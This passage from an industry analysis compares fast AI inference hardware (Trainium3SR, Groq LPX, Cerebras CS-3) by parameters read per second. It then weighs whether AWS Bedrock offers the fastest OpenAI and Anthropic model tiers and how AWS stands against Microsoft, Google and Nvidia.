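| System | Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens per second | Parameters read per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3SR | Ergo | 55 billion | 2,200 | 121 trillion |
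| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3,400 | 105 trillion |
| Jalapeño | DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 700 | 26 trillion |
| Trainium3 | Ergo | 55 billion | 400 | 22 trillion |
| CS-3 | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | 3,000 | 15 trillion |
| Jalapeño | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 billion | 1,400 | 7 trillion |

By this measure, Trainium3SR reads parameters slightly faster than LPX, even though its output speed is a third lower. Both read parameters four to six times as fast as the two HBM systems do on large models. AWS's preview system therefore looks competitive with Nvidia's, at least in the demonstrations each company chose.

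The measure works poorly for small models. The same Jalapeño chip reaches 26 trillion on DeepSeek R1 but only 7 trillion on GPT-OSS-120B. Reading a small model takes so little time that delays between chips account for most of the time per token. The CS-3's low figure therefore reflects the small size of GPT-OSS-120B more than the performance of the wafer. Drafting raises the figure, because a system that accepts three drafted tokens per pass reads the model only once for all of them. Amazon has not disclosed whether it used drafting for Ergo, or how long the prompts were.

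Only two pairs of systems in the table run the same model. The CS-3 is about twice as fast as Jalapeño on GPT-OSS-120B, and Trainium3SR is five and a half times as fast as Trainium3 alone on Ergo. Neither pair compares AWS with a competitor. To make that comparison possible, Cerebras or Nvidia would have to run Ergo, or AWS would have to publish a speed for an open-weight model that the others already serve.

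### Whether Bedrock sells the fastest versions

Bedrock gets OpenAI's new models quickly. AWS announced general availability of GPT-6 Astra on 8 September (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was on Bedrock within a day of its release on 17 November. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists its Bedrock price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charges. A version that runs in one US region costs 10% more.

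OpenAI offers Fast and Ultrafast modes to everyone who uses GPT-6 Astra through its own service, but Bedrock doesn't pass requests on to that service. According to OpenAI's developer guide, Bedrock runs the models on infrastructure that AWS manages. AWS therefore can't simply resell Ultrafast. It would need suitable hardware in its own data centers and software to make the model run fast on it.

Bedrock's Priority tier shortens the queue but doesn't promise faster hardware. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (2025) describes Priority as a premium service that moves a customer's requests ahead of others when demand is high. If a request would otherwise wait three seconds and the response would take 20 seconds to generate, Priority might cut the total from 23 seconds to 20, while generating output eight times as fast would cut it to 5.5.

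OpenAI's main models may not have even this tier on Bedrock. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.x Models*, the documentation for a sample project, lists "Standard tier only" for those models. OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock* includes service tiers among the features that Bedrock supports or is expected to support, but doesn't specify which tiers. Neither document settles the question for Astra. A customer who wants Ultrafast in early December will probably have to buy it from OpenAI. When OpenAI and AWS expanded their partnership on 1 December, OpenAI led with cybersecurity models, credits for eligible customers and joint engineering support.

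A coding agent that writes 50,000 tokens spends almost 18 minutes generating text at 47 tokens per second, but a little over two minutes at 375. Astra may run somewhat faster or slower on AWS's hardware than the 47 that Vercel lists. AWS can run Ergo at 2,200 tokens per second, but that doesn't help a company that wants Astra at 375.

AWS probably has the hardware to add Ultrafast to Bedrock, since Astra's version runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and AWS has a very large fleet of Nvidia chips. But OpenAI would have to share its improved software for those GPUs with AWS, and AWS would have to set aside GPUs it could otherwise use to serve more people at ordinary speed. OpenAI may also prefer to keep its most expensive tier for customers who buy from it directly. Neither company has discussed this publicly.

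Anthropic's models are in a similar position. When Anthropic introduced its fast mode in February 2026, it sold the mode only directly, not through Bedrock or other clouds, and it's unclear whether that has changed. Even this mode is slow next to the SRAM systems. Er writes that GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast was five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode and 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. Sol ran at up to 750 tokens per second, which puts the two Claude models at about 150 and 68. No company appears to sell Claude at several hundred tokens per second, so AWS, which runs Claude on Trainium at very large scale, could be the first.

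For now, AWS's showcase model for its fast hardware is Ergo. Xie and colleagues call its design "very conservative" and find no architectural ideas in it from after January 2025, although they approve of Amazon's decision to concentrate on training data instead. Ergo may still be a good model, but customers who have built products around Claude or GPT would have to test it on their own work before switching, and many won't do that for speed alone.

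### AWS's strengths and weaknesses

AWS's main advantage is the number of companies that already use it. Haranas describes it as a $184 billion business. Its customers can add a Bedrock model more easily than they can approve a new supplier, which should give AWS time to catch up with rivals that have faster chips.

Bedrock sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but this is a limited advantage because Microsoft and Google Cloud can offer both too. Microsoft already sells them. Google Cloud has sold Claude for years, and the documentation menu on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* page now lists Google Cloud beside Amazon Bedrock as a provider. The first of the three to run both model families at very high speed would offer something the other two don't.

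AWS also has two routes to fast decode, Trainium3SR and Cerebras, and no other large cloud company has shown two. If Trainium3SR has faults or stays scarce, AWS can rely more on Cerebras, and if the Cerebras launch slips again, Trainium3SR may already be out of preview. Neither route helps a customer who needs fast output this week and isn't in the preview, but that customer can go to OpenAI or to Cerebras's own cloud.

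### How much of the March lead remains

In March, Amazon suggested that its service would be ready before Nvidia's Groq system. Nvidia's system reached full production in August, and the AWS service still hasn't opened.

AWS's announced exclusivity has also lost most of its value, because Cerebras now runs split inference in its own cloud with AMD's GPUs. AWS Marketplace sells that cloud service, so AWS customers may be able to buy split inference there before Bedrock offers it.

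AWS could still be the first large cloud company to offer Cerebras's systems, but not by much, because Andrew Feldman expects revenue from Microsoft to begin in the same quarter as the Bedrock launch. The reference design from Cerebras and NVIDIA should also let other companies move faster than AWS did. It specifies how to connect the two systems and move the KV cache between them, problems that AWS had to solve for Trainium and its own network. Operators can also shift GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes.

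Trainium gives AWS a cost advantage that its rivals can't yet copy. A competitor that pairs the CS-3 with Nvidia's GB300 will pay more for prefill than AWS if the results from Chen and colleagues hold for that stage alone. AWS's overall saving is probably modest, because the wafers likely account for most of the cost. If the wafers made up 80% of the cost and Trainium cut the other 20% by a third, the whole service would cost about 7% less.

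AWS's best claim to a lead now comes from Trainium3SR, its SRAM chip, which was not part of the March announcement. Microsoft, Google and Oracle can all buy wafers from Cerebras or LPX from Nvidia, but Amazon has not offered to sell them Trainium3SR. For customers to notice this advantage, AWS would need to run Claude or GPT on Trainium3SR before Microsoft runs them on Cerebras's machines.
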